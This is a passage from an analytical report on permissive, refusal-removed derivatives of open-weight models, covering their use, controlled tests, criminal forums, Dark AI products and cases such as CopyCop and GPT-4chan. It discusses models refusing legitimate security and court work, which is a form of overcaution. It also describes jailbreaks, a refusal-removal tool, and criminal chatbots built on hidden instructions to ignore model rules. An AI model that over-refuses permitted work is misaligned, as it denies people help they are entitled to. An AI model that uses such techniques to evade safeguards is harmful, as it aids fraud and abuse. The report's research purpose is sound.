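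Developers started about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began months before Weidmann's tool came out. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a service that lets people easily download and run models. Dolphin models power 30% of the projects, and 10a Labs thinks the main reason is that Ollama offers them by default. This is a problem for the discovery argument, because if developers pick Dolphin for being the easiest to install, its popularity is weak evidence of which norms they prefer.

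10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. It had no label for harmless projects, so a program that summarises documents would at best be labelled "ambiguous". The malicious label is also broad, covering not only hacking, fraud and malware but any project designed for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe a program that writes explicit fiction. There were only 358 cybersecurity tools, malware generators and erotic projects in total, so at least 53 of the 411 malicious projects must belong to other categories, such as chatbots.

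Lin and colleagues found a very different proportion among the 229 GitHub applications they identified that used uncensored models. Two security professionals reviewed the applications by hand and classed 14 (6%) as malicious. Most had benign purposes, such as document processing, voice assistance and medical advice. None of the 14 was a hacking tool; 11 were for role-play, including one that imitates Hitler, and three were for storytelling.

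Some of the gap between 6% and 25% may come from the searches, since Lin and colleagues looked for the names of models while 10a Labs also searched for terms describing applications. The later period could also contribute. But the two percentages measure different things, because one team's malicious group contains no hacking tools and the other's centres on them, so neither should be used as "the malicious share" in an estimate of harm.

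Commercial websites look worse than GitHub. Lin and colleagues started with 853 services that advertised uncensored AI and could confirm that 52 ran on open uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 hacking help or malicious code, and 8 erotic stories, with some offering more than one. The search favoured sexual services because two of the seven directories it used list nothing else. About 70% of the 52 charged for access, and nearly half broke the licence of a model they used.

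One of them, Muah.AI, sells erotic role-play and reportedly hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse. Lin and colleagues say it has more than 14,000 active users, "many" of them paying $19.99 a month, but they could confirm only 183 accounts whose owners mentioned paying, which they rightly call a lower bound.

The same team searched three underground forums and, after filtering 16,106 listings, found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other twelve experienced users explained how to set up a private alternative. WYSU describes a similar exchange, in which a forum user who wanted AI to make scam calls was pointed to Weidmann's tool. These posts are good evidence that some criminals want permissive models. Thirty-two is few for three large forums, but one post can have many readers, and criminals who have a working method have little reason to post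 about it.

### From files to victims

To get from these counts to the number of people harmed, a researcher would need several figures that no repository contains. Roughly,

victims = downloads × users per download × share of users who abuse the model × victims per abuser.

Suppose a derivative model has 10,000 downloads, each by a different user. If one user in 1,000 is a fraudster and each fraudster cheats 50 people, there are 500 victims. If only one user in 100,000 is a fraudster, the expected number of victims is 5. The model's page would look the same in either case. Some of the victims would have lost their money anyway, because the fraudster would have used another tool.

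Application labels have the same problem. A label describes what a developer built, or appears to have built, but a project with no users does no harm. The one malware generator for which 10a Labs gives a star count had 25 stars, some of which may have come from curious students or from researchers monitoring it. A prolific fraudster could run all his scams through an ordinary chatbot that 10a Labs classed as ambiguous. Counting malicious projects can therefore overstate or understate the harm, and there is no obvious way to tell which.

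### What people want permissive models for

Downloads are no better as a measure of benefit, but several studies look at what people are after.

Many people want chatbots to refuse less. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of survey participants had deliberately tried to get past a chatbot's refusals. They were about equally likely to do it for entertainment, to explore what the chatbot could do, or to get specific information. Those seeking specific information could include both novelists and would-be poisoners, but 28% of a general sample is too many people for most of them to be criminals.

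*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home. The researchers used software to group posts from March 2023 to January 2025 by topic, then read a selection closely. Forum members complained that the filters on commercial models were paternalistic, and one compared a model limited for safety to "a dull knife that can't cut". Members used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and defended the role-play as safer than conventional pornography. They also liked being able to set their own safety standards, which is the closest the study comes to an experiment with values.

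The members thought the risk of misuse was low, or at least that bad actors would exist with or without the models. They may be right, but they benefit from the models, and the targets of scams don't post there. One member, noting how much OpenAI learns from ChatGPT's traffic, called for a "renaissance in feedback loops" among open developers.

The largest source of numbers is OpenRouter, the reseller that lists Venice's model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. They couldn't read the conversations, so they relied on an automatic classifier that labelled about 0.25% of prompts and responses, using at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. Role-play made up about 52% of the tokens processed by open-weight models in mid-2025, and programming made up between 15% and 20%.

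That 52% for role-play covers more than pornography. Across all models on the service, open and closed, the classifier labelled nearly 60% of role-play tokens as role-playing games, 15.6% as resources for writers and 15.4% as adult content. If open models had the same mix, adult role-play would make up about 8% of their traffic (0.52 × 0.154). The true share may well be higher, because people who want explicit material have a reason to avoid closed models.

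Permissive derivatives can't be credited with all of this role-play either. The open-weight models with the most traffic came from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, and none of the ten largest sources is known mainly for uncensored models. Closed models still handled 42% of role-play tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. Most people who want AI role-play evidently manage with models whose refusals haven't been removed. But OpenRouter's data doesn't cover what people run at home, where one would expect the most private uses to be.

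Sexual uses are even more prominent in makers' own descriptions of their models. Lin and colleagues matched keywords in the model pages and found 3,446 models for erotic role-play and 2,369 for erotic stories, against 413 for offensive cybersecurity, 390 for medical advice and anatomy, and 238 for hateful or insulting speech. Some models are counted in more than one group. The researchers class all of these groups, including the medical one, as "malicious functionalities", but much of the list is private adult fiction, which has no effect on third parties.

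Security work has a stronger claim to wider social value. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Overall, 12.2% of the requests got a refusal or a watered-down answer. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them). Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim.

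Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can use a model without refusals. That is a good argument for giving defenders one too, and WYSU quotes Hunter suggesting that police could use modified models to simulate terrorist attacks. But the study doesn't show that defenders need a permissive derivative. It tested three models, all from 2024, and their refusal rates ranged from 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 6.6% for Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with Meta's safety training intact. Switching from Claude to Llama would have avoided about two thirds of the refusals without removing any safeguards.

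The best example of an experiment with values is the American search company Perplexity's retraining of R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 avoided or sanitised answers on subjects that the Chinese state censors. *R1 1776* describes how Perplexity retrained the model to answer them and published the result. Perplexity tested the new version on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and AI models as judges, and reports that its mathematics and reasoning did not suffer. Perplexity calls the new answers "unbiased", though some readers in China might disagree.

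Lin and colleagues include R1 1776 among their uncensored models, where it ranks second by likes. Its page showed 57,030 downloads in a month. Few of those can have come from hobbyists running it at home, since its 671 billion parameters take up about 1.3 terabytes at sixteen bits each. Other people have since made 11 fine-tunes of it. DeepSeek was very unlikely to release such a model itself, and nobody else could have made it without the weights.

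## What controlled tests of permissive models show

Researchers can test how permissive models behave by sending the same requests to modified and unmodified models and comparing the answers. Counting repositories labeled "uncensored" does not show this, because anyone can apply the label. Such tests are good at measuring how readily a model answers, but they are much weaker evidence of harm. Few of them examine whether permissive derivatives have different values or just refuse less, which is the question the market argument depends on.

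### Twenty modified models

Besides counting repositories, Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models, choosing large, recent ones from the main families that would run on a powerful home computer. Five ordinary models served as controls. DeepSeek R1 drafted the prompts, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand into a set of 50. They cover fraud, drug-making, hacking, prejudice, disinformation, and breaches of European and Chinese AI rules. Nearly all are blunt requests, with no attempt to trick the model.

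Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to sort the answers into six categories and counted full or partial compliance as compliance. On 300 answers that Sokhansanj also classified by hand, GPT-5's classifications matched the manual ones on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time, compared with 68.3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One unmodified model, a small one that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, raised the second average by complying with 39% of the prompts. The other four averaged about 14%.

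Model size made little difference to compliance. The sixth most compliant model had about 14 billion parameters, fewer than many of those below it, and the second most compliant was a compressed copy. People with ordinary hardware can therefore run a model that refuses very little. A small model that complies as readily as a large one may still give worse answers, which this test would not detect.

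The 61-point gap is too large for design flaws alone to explain, but the test isn't precise enough to justify reporting results to decimal places. For most of the 20 permissive models, the controls didn't include the original model, so some of the gap may reflect differences between model families.

### Why compliance is not harm

Nearly half of the prompts concern Chinese rules, and about seven of those are requests for things that are lawful in many countries, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, or a post questioning the Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution. Writing the poem earns a model the same credit for "compliance" as writing a phishing script aimed at elderly people.

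Even the phishing script harmed nobody, because a researcher requested it and it was never sent to pensioners. An answer does harm only if someone wants it for a bad purpose, it works, and they use it. Sokhansanj's scoring doesn't measure any of these conditions. It does show that modification rarely broke the models, since only about 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense, but a fluent answer can still be wrong.

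A pilot test of terrorist misuse comes a step closer to measuring harm. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, described it in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The team graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, about 90 per model. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 types of misuse on the organisation's list and were asked one at a time, with no follow-up.

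The team graded both compliance and "uplift", meaning how far an answer went beyond what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. Software ran equivalent web searches to set the baseline, and about a third of all answers gave real help beyond it. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they gave a warning and then supplied the content.

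Two of the 27 were permissive derivatives that other people had made and published. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Hadley gives no uplift scores for these two, so it isn't clear whether their answers were more useful than those of ordinary models. Hadley recommends measuring willingness and uplift separately, because a model that complies but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that reliably refuses.

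Models complied with an average of 17% of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Those averages include the two derivatives. If the derivatives complied equally often whatever the stated reason, and every model got the same number of prompts, average compliance for the other 25 rose from about 11% to about 38%. Removing refusals therefore helps a terrorist who admits a harmful purpose more than one who is willing to lie about it.

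### Needless refusals

Permissive models ought to do best on legitimate requests that ordinary models refuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) studied one such case at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use AI models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. Some rulings describe sexual violence in detail, and the models sometimes refuse to process them or add a warning nobody asked for.

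The team built 5,200 prompts from 100 of the most disturbing extracts and tested Llama 3.3 before and after removing its refusals with Weidmann's tool. Refusals fell from 6.8% to zero and warnings from 7.9% to 5.1%, while translation quality hardly changed. The modified model also tended to keep crucial details of some offences that the original had left out of its summaries, although the AI judges often disagreed about which summaries were incomplete.

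The modified model did much worse on other tests. On a standard set of harmful requests, the success rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%, compared with 82.5% for an already published permissive derivative of the same original model. The modified model's score on a test of truthfulness also fell 7.1 points, from 71.5 to 64.4.

The team did not publish the modified model, so the court's staff could benefit without exposing anyone else to most of that risk. The team still needed open weights and a public tool, but the case supports letting institutions modify models for their own use more than distributing the modified models to everyone.

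It is also unclear how much the court needed the modification. Adding one sentence telling the original Llama that it worked for the court halved its refusals on a sample of the prompts. Alibaba's unmodified Qwen3 never refused or added a warning. Choosing a different ordinary model would also have avoided most of the refusals of Campbell and colleagues' security requests.

### Do permissive models have different values?

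Few researchers have compared models' moral or political answers before and after modification, and the existing studies are small or cover one model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) is the most direct test of moral judgement. It gave three open-weight models 48 moral scenarios with fixed choices, before and after removing their refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Scenarios judged correctly, before and after |
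|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 57.5%, 0% | 36, 38 |
| Qwen | 100%, 0% | 42, 39 |
| Llama | 90%, 47.5% | 36, 29 |

OLMo and Qwen stopped refusing but judged right and wrong about as before, with changes no larger than those from random edits of the same size. Llama's moral judgement dropped well outside the range for random edits, and the drop began at a weaker edit that had not yet reduced refusals.

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the difference to what drives each model's refusals. OLMo formed its internal representation of moral content before refusal training, and its refusals respond mainly to a narrow signal that a request is harmful. About three quarters of what drives them lies outside the moral representation. Llama's refusals depend more broadly on moral content, so removing them also damaged some of its judgement.

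However, the seven additional wrong answers may reflect worse judgment rather than a new morality, since the test scores responses against an answer key. Its 48 scenarios are also too few to detect subtle changes. A score of 75% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate shift in OLMo or Qwen.

Removing refusals can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with refusing. Fafuła (2026) tested this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* ("abliteration" is a common name for editing out a model's refusals). Two original models and their permissive derivatives predicted whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall each week. The four models made 21,600 decisions over 18 weeks, counting all five attempts at each prediction. The original models never refused to make a prediction.

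Given identical evidence, the Gemma derivative still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than its original, and the Qwen derivative 7.4 points more often. Both used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Stated confidence fell slightly in the Gemma derivative but rose in the Qwen derivative, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edit only reveals views the model already had.

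Fafuła tested only one maker's work, on one task in one language, and the optimism may be part of a general tendency to be agreeable. But the result is enough to reject the common assumption that a permissive derivative differs from the original only in lacking its refusals. It also makes download counts harder to interpret, because people who prefer the derivative may like its optimism rather than its permissiveness, and its maker probably doesn't know about the optimism.

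Some values that seem new in a permissive model were already in the original. *Silenced Biases* (2025) reports that models which refuse to choose between demographic groups show clear preferences once researchers suppress the refusals. One model disproportionately picked overweight people when the question was about something negative, though nobody had tuned it to do so. Sokhansanj's modified models, however, showed their smallest rise in compliance on prompts that asked for prejudice, so removing refusals doesn't make a model comply equally with every kind of request.

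### Political answers

R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek R1, is a better candidate for a model with a different outlook. *R1dacted* (2025) tested it on 10,030 political prompts that the original had censored, and R1 1776 censored none of them. Only 2.7% of the original's censored answers were outright refusals. Nearly all the rest were stock replies that avoided the question, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed most of what Perplexity changed.

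R1 1776 answered more questions than the original R1, but not more accurately. When the researchers got the original R1 to answer too, GPT-4.1 judged the original's answers more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 did in 62.5%. In one case, according to GPT-4.1, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. AI judges can share a bias, but these results suggest that an uncensored model is not necessarily more truthful.

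They also suggest that R1 could give informative answers all along. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a thin mask over a neutral core nor an unchangeable part of the model. That seems right, since Perplexity removed one government's restrictions but left the outlook that the model's other training had given it.

Refusals in Western models can also be political. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), researchers removed the political element from models' processing of a set of sensitive prompts. A small Llama model's refusal rate fell by nearly 50 percentage points. Anyone who removes such refusals changes the model's political behaviour, perhaps without intending to.

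Training aimed at something other than refusals can change a model's moral scores. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examined models in which narrow training on trivia or code had caused broader misbehavior. Their average score on a measure of moral foundations, such as care and authority, went from −0.319 to 0.004, and corrective training brought it back to −0.238. As far as I know, nobody has applied a measure like this to a broad sample of permissive derivatives.

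### What a better test would measure

A good test would compare each derivative with its original model under the same instructions, and include derivatives from many makers. It would separately measure how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses legitimate ones, how it judges moral questions on which reasonable people disagree, and how it answers political questions. Questions with an answer key can show that a model's judgement has got worse, but only disputed questions, such as those about euthanasia, can show that its outlook is different.

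The test would also need controls. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that irrelevant context can change a model's moral judgements, so researchers should reword each question and ask it several times. Random edits, like those in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, would show how much change any tampering causes. Using 1,000 scenarios instead of 48 would reduce the margin of error from about 12 points to under 3. The test should also count both open refusals and silent omissions, which *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) treats separately.

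Most of this takes few resources, and the community around these models has thought about part of it. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer of a leaderboard for uncensored models planned to add a political test and report its result separately from the main score. Separating the two is right, because a model can be very willing to answer and still have the same politics as the model it was fine-tuned from.

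### One dimension of value

How often a model should refuse depends on values, specifically how far to trust adults with information and how much weight to give to people they might hurt. Permissive derivatives do test those values, but one that relaxes refusals across many subjects is a crude test, because a user who wants frank answers about drug doses has to accept a model that will also help with fraud. Choosing that model shows only that the user prefers it overall to the original. Makers would learn more from derivatives that each relaxed refusals on a single subject.

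Adding more general derivatives does little to help. In Collina and colleagues' analysis, competition works well when some weighted mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. Suppose a set of derivatives share one outlook V and differ only in how permissive they are, so that model i has the goals

Uᵢ = V + tᵢR,

where R is the value of answering requests that the original would refuse, and tᵢ is how far model i goes in that direction. Any mix with weights wᵢ then equals

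(Σwᵢ)V + (Σwᵢtᵢ)R.

The most and least permissive models can together produce every such mix, so additional models add no new mixes and bring a user whose outlook differs from V no closer to a good match. Fafuła's results show that real derivatives don't share V exactly, but accidental differences, such as optimism about Polish shares, are a poor substitute for an outlook that somebody chose.

The discovery argument therefore covers far fewer models than one would expect from the repository counts. It applies well to R1 1776 but gives much weaker support to the thousands of derivatives whose makers only removed refusals. Those have to be defended mainly by what they let people do. Some of their users may want a model with different values and choose one without refusals because nothing closer is available. Sokhansanj suggests offering these users models they can align with their own or their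 community's values, so that they have less reason to use a fully uncensored one.

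## What crime records show about scams and harassment text

A model that will write a phishing letter for a researcher will also write one for a fraudster, but laboratory tests can't show how many fraudsters have asked. Scam victims usually can't tell us either, because they rarely know whether software wrote the messages, let alone which model. The most direct evidence comes from places where criminals talk to each other.

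### What people say on cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. Forum members discuss hacking, romance scams, search-engine fraud, cheating at video games and ways to make money with little effort. The researchers searched for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "generative" and kept the threads that began after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Two researchers analysed 3,203 of them by hand, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

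"Dark AI" products are chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, and often as retrained for crime. Forum members begged for free access to them, speculated about the future of hacking, and pasted in conversations to show that a bot would discuss illegal things, but they hardly ever reported that one had helped them commit a crime. Many reviews called the products not very useful, and there was no significant sign that beginners got working tools from them. Discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024. Even WormGPT, the best-known product, never came up in 25 or more threads at a time.

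Forum members preferred mainstream products and mentioned ChatGPT more than any other product the researchers counted. When ChatGPT refused a request, they mostly tried jailbreaks, which are prompts carefully worded to get around the refusal. By late 2024 members were frustrated that a jailbreak often worked for only a few days. Some then turned to open-weight models that run offline, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the file. They found these models slow, demanding on hardware and much less capable.

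That complaint is the closest the study comes to a criminal's assessment of open-weight models, and it is unfavorable. It may already be out of date. WYSU reported in May 2026 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so someone downloading a model today gets a much better one than those forum members complained about in 2024.

AI made the most difference to schemes that people had already automated. Operators of junk websites use it to mass-produce articles that attract visitors from Google and earn advertising money. Others run social media bots or sell AI-generated e-books, often earning no more than a few hundred dollars a week. Romance scammers use AI to keep more conversations going at once, or to make a few more convincing. One seller of fake sexual content described replying to customers in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, making a live video call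 with a fake face. All this still took a lot of human work. Some romance scammers complained that AI was bad for business, because lonely people were talking to chatbots instead and the rest had become more suspicious.

Few of these jobs need a permissive model, because an ordinary chatbot has little reason to refuse the individual requests. A romance scammer's messages are mostly affectionate small talk, and an article about cryptocurrency looks harmless even if it is one of a thousand published to mislead a search engine. A request for malware does look criminal, but forum members already had ready-made scripts for that, many of them free.

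Hughes and colleagues nevertheless conclude that refusals do some good. Having to find a new jailbreak every week won't stop a determined criminal, but it makes working at scale harder. Permissive derivatives remove this obstacle, which weakens the argument some of their makers give that criminals will get what they want anyway.

### How far the forum evidence reaches

The study deliberately excludes organised crime groups and states. It covers forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups and people who keep quiet about a profitable method. Hughes and colleagues reply that if a tool worked well, they would expect someone to be selling it, or at least sharing guides to it, on the forums. That argument is reasonable for services but weaker for permissive derivatives, which are mostly free and so may have no market to observe.

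Only 300 of the threads that the two researchers analysed came from a simple random draw, spread across forums and dates. If none of those 300 described a success with Dark AI, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or nearly 1,000 threads, though the 20,000 extra discussions make a figure that high unlikely. The study's counts of product names cover WormGPT and six mainstream products but leave out Qwen, Llama and Dolphin, so they can't show how often forum members talked about the models that most permissive derivatives come from.

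The first sample also ended just after releases of permissive derivatives began to rise sharply, so it provides almost no evidence about Weidmann's refusal-removing tool. A revised version of the study extends the data to 10 July 2026 and reports that many forum members had started using Claude for programming, much as ordinary developers had. They mostly used it for generic code, and beginners still struggled to get anything useful from it. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate because the companies kept blocking them.

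This update is thinner than the original. The researchers read 575 threads, 548 of which an AI model had picked out as being about AI-assisted programming. They had found earlier that threads chosen this way gave a misleading picture on their own, because they missed more common uses of AI. The update could easily have missed a change in how scammers write their messages. Its data also end almost five months before December 2026, which is a long time in this field.

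### Chatbots sold to criminals

Security companies describe the same market in more alarming terms. They know a lot about it, but they also sell protection, and Hughes and colleagues warn that such companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major trends.

Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, treats WormGPT as a real product that showed criminals would pay for a subscription to an uncensored chatbot. Unit 42 says the developer shut it down in mid-2023, blaming the publicity, and imitators took over the name.

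Sceptics accept that somebody sold WormGPT but doubt that it offered much. Hughes and colleagues quote a post from people who claimed to have developed a well-publicised criminal chatbot, but don't name the chatbot. The posters called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get similar results from GPT-J, a free open-weight model. WormGPT reportedly ran on GPT-J, but the post may be about a successor, because it dates from 2024 and Unit 42 says WormGPT had closed by then. If WormGPT was little more than GPT-J, its customers were renting a weak base model that nobody had ever trained to refuse.

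The Record reported that Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, had examined later products sold as "WormGPT" and found that they ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, and Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. The sellers had added hidden instructions telling the models to ignore their own rules, without retraining either one.

| Product | What it probably runs on | A permissive derivative? | Evidence of customers |
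|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | GPT-J | Unclear, since GPT-J had no refusals to remove | Forum interest, few reports of success |
| "WormGPT" variants (2025) | Grok and Mixtral with hidden instructions | No | Not established |
| Kriminal (2026) | Mainly Grok | No | Seller claims over 2,300 active users |
| Luciferus (2026) | Possibly Qwen | Possibly | None published |

Kriminal shows that a seller's description of its product can be unreliable. Its makers told criminals that it was not a jailbreak of someone else's model. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the site's own code listed its suppliers, with Grok as the main one. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) adds that the chatbot's answers about itself agreed with the code. Those answers are weak evidence, but the code is hard to explain unless Kriminal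 relied on other developers' models.

Luciferus is a better candidate for a permissive derivative. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos spotted an advertisement for it on Exploit, a hacking forum, on 24 August 2026. The seller had joined in April and had posted 21 times. The advertisement promised answers without moral limits from a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, for $35 to $75 a month. The service's website listed the subscriptions under different names and at lower prices, from $22 to about $47.

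Sophos could not verify the claims about the model. It suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus was built on Alibaba's Qwen. Its researchers asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely, and the chatbot supplied code with an explanation in Russian. They didn't run the code. So Luciferus will answer at least one plainly criminal request, but no outsider has shown that the code works or that anyone has bought a subscription.

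Sophos concludes that services like this let less skilled criminals do what only experienced developers could do before. One untested program is weak evidence for that conclusion, which also conflicts with what beginners on the forums reported. An advertisement doesn't prove that anyone bought the product or used it to harm others. In 2026 Hughes and colleagues saw a notable rise in forum members cheating each other, often by selling fake access to Claude, so some buyers of criminal AI are probably being scammed themselves.

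Other security companies describe the market similarly. Cisco Talos reports that some criminals use uncensored models while others jailbreak legitimate ones. Rapid7 found that most criminal AI services rely on jailbreaks, repackaged commercial products or fine-tuned open-weight models, with little sign of original models. Permissive derivatives are part of this market, but nobody has published a credible estimate of their share. Counting every product marketed as uncensored would badly overstate it.

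### A ransomware gang and a propaganda network

Two investigations partly fill the forum study's gap on organised groups. The first concerns The Gentlemen, a gang that locks companies' computers and demands payment. The gang claimed 328 victims in the first months of 2026, about a tenth of all the ransomware victims that gangs announced worldwide. In May 2026 someone offered its internal chats for sale and leaked samples. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) describes six months of the gang's messages.

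The members used AI selectively. Their administrator said he had built a control panel in three days with AI help, but that someone who understood the code still had to correct it. Another member shared a version of Qwen 3.5 with its refusals removed and praised its lack of restrictions. A third suggested running Qwen 3.5 on rented hardware to sort through stolen data. These messages show that a serious criminal group knew about permissive derivatives and was interested in them, but not that anyone used one in an attack.

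Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* goes further, quoting a report that lists open-weight models without safety filters among the things the gang needed to succeed. The list also includes generous pay for partners, a supply of stolen logins and a rival gang's leaked methods. Those three are enough to explain a ransomware gang's success, and nothing in the messages KELA describes suggests that the models were essential.

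The second investigation comes closest to tracing a real campaign to permissive versions of open-weight models. CopyCop is a covert Russian network that publishes fake news sites to weaken support for Ukraine. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes more than 300 websites to the network in 2025 alone, and says they were very likely run by John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow, with support from Russian military intelligence. The report identifies two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, that the network was "likely" using to write articles.

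Even here, it's unclear how much harm came from the models' lack of refusals. The models mostly seem to have rewritten ordinary news stories in bulk, which made the sites look like working newspapers. People probably prepared the most damaging material themselves, including fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or been mentioned on social media, while the other 29 were just republishing news.

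Open weights clearly helped CopyCop, but the contribution of the permissive fine-tuning is much harder to see. Recorded Future suggests that CopyCop freed itself from relying on Western AI companies by running its own models, but an unmodified Llama would have done that too. Removing the refusals would help only where the original model would have declined to write the article, and it may not have declined to rewrite a news story with a political slant. Recorded Future calls the improvements in the network's methods marginal.

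### GPT-4chan

The best-documented case of abusive text from a fine-tuned open-weight model is also one of the oldest. In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist, antisemitic and misogynistic abuse is normal. *Automated Trolling*, a university case study, reports that the training data contained more than 134 million posts.

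Kilcher then deployed bots running the model on the same board without telling its users. According to The Gradient (2022), the bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in 24 hours. Users were confused at first, but the number of posts soon convinced them that they were dealing with a bot.

Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He had approached the company before the release, but its tool for restricting access wasn't ready. Hugging Face at first left the model up. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database that the page clearly warned about the model's problems and that the company had switched off the feature for trying it in a browser. After further criticism, Hugging Face restricted downloads with the tool, which it had rushed out, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether.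 By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere.

Critics and Kilcher then disputed whether the bots had harmed anyone. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher quoted by Fortune (2022), objected that the bots had posted discriminatory comments on a forum with many underage users, and that no research ethics board would have approved the experiment. Kilcher called it a prank and argued that users of /pol/ expected both bots and vile language. He asked critics for one concrete instance of harm that people couldn't have caused with an existing model.

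The second half of that defence has some force, since 30,000 more hateful posts on a board full of them may have changed little for its regular readers. The demand for a concrete victim is much weaker. The Gradient compares it to releasing malware and pointing out a few days later that nobody has reported any damage. Harm from hateful text also tends to build up across many posts, so it would be hard to trace to any one of them. The one person who clearly suffered abuse was Oakden-Rayner, who received transphobic and other hateful messages after criticising the project. Kilcher condemned those messages, which, as far as anyone knows, people wrote without help from the model.

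GPT-4chan complicates the case for variety in AI values because it was tuned to an outlook, and the market argument best supports models of that kind. But unlike a Catholic model, a model tuned to the outlook of /pol/ routinely produces abuse. Whether the abuse reaches anyone depends on what the user does with it. A researcher could use the model privately to train software that detects hate speech. Kilcher could have served such researchers by sending the model on request, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations.

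It is doubtful that the experiment taught anyone much about values. Kilcher reported that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test. The Gradient points out that all the models scored worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, because the test targets popular misconceptions. Fine-tuning that made the answers more random would therefore have raised the score. Kilcher later said he had meant to expose a flaw in the test. That would be a useful result, but he could have shown it without the 30,000 posts on a public forum.

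### Tracing text to a model

GPT-4chan can be linked to specific abusive posts because its maker announced what he had done. No public report since then appears to show investigators tracing written harassment of a named person to a permissive derivative. The CopyCop network once set up a fake BBC site to target Mike Wendling, a journalist. Recorded Future documented that site before it found the network's Llama models, and nothing links those models to the site's text.

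Scams are no better documented. No public investigation seems to have traced a particular fraud from its victim back to a permissive derivative. The forum exchange about Weidmann's tool and scam calls shows only intent. WYSU's other examples are mostly people's own claims. For instance, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room said they had used an uncensored model to research explosives.

One explanation is that harassers were never short of text, since anyone can type a threat in a few seconds. A model adds volume, but posting at volume requires many accounts that a platform won't block. Kilcher made this point in his own defence, saying that most websites require logins that would have defeated his method and that even 4chan had blocked him. The forum study supports him. Hughes and colleagues describe members using racks of mobile phones and connections routed through private homes to disguise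 bots as people. A permissive model does not help harassers get accounts or keep them from being blocked.

The same researchers consider harassment a more urgent concern than AI-assisted hacking, but the clearest example they found was of someone selling fake nude pictures of real women, not sending abusive messages. They also think mainstream platforms and tools account for most AI-assisted harassment.

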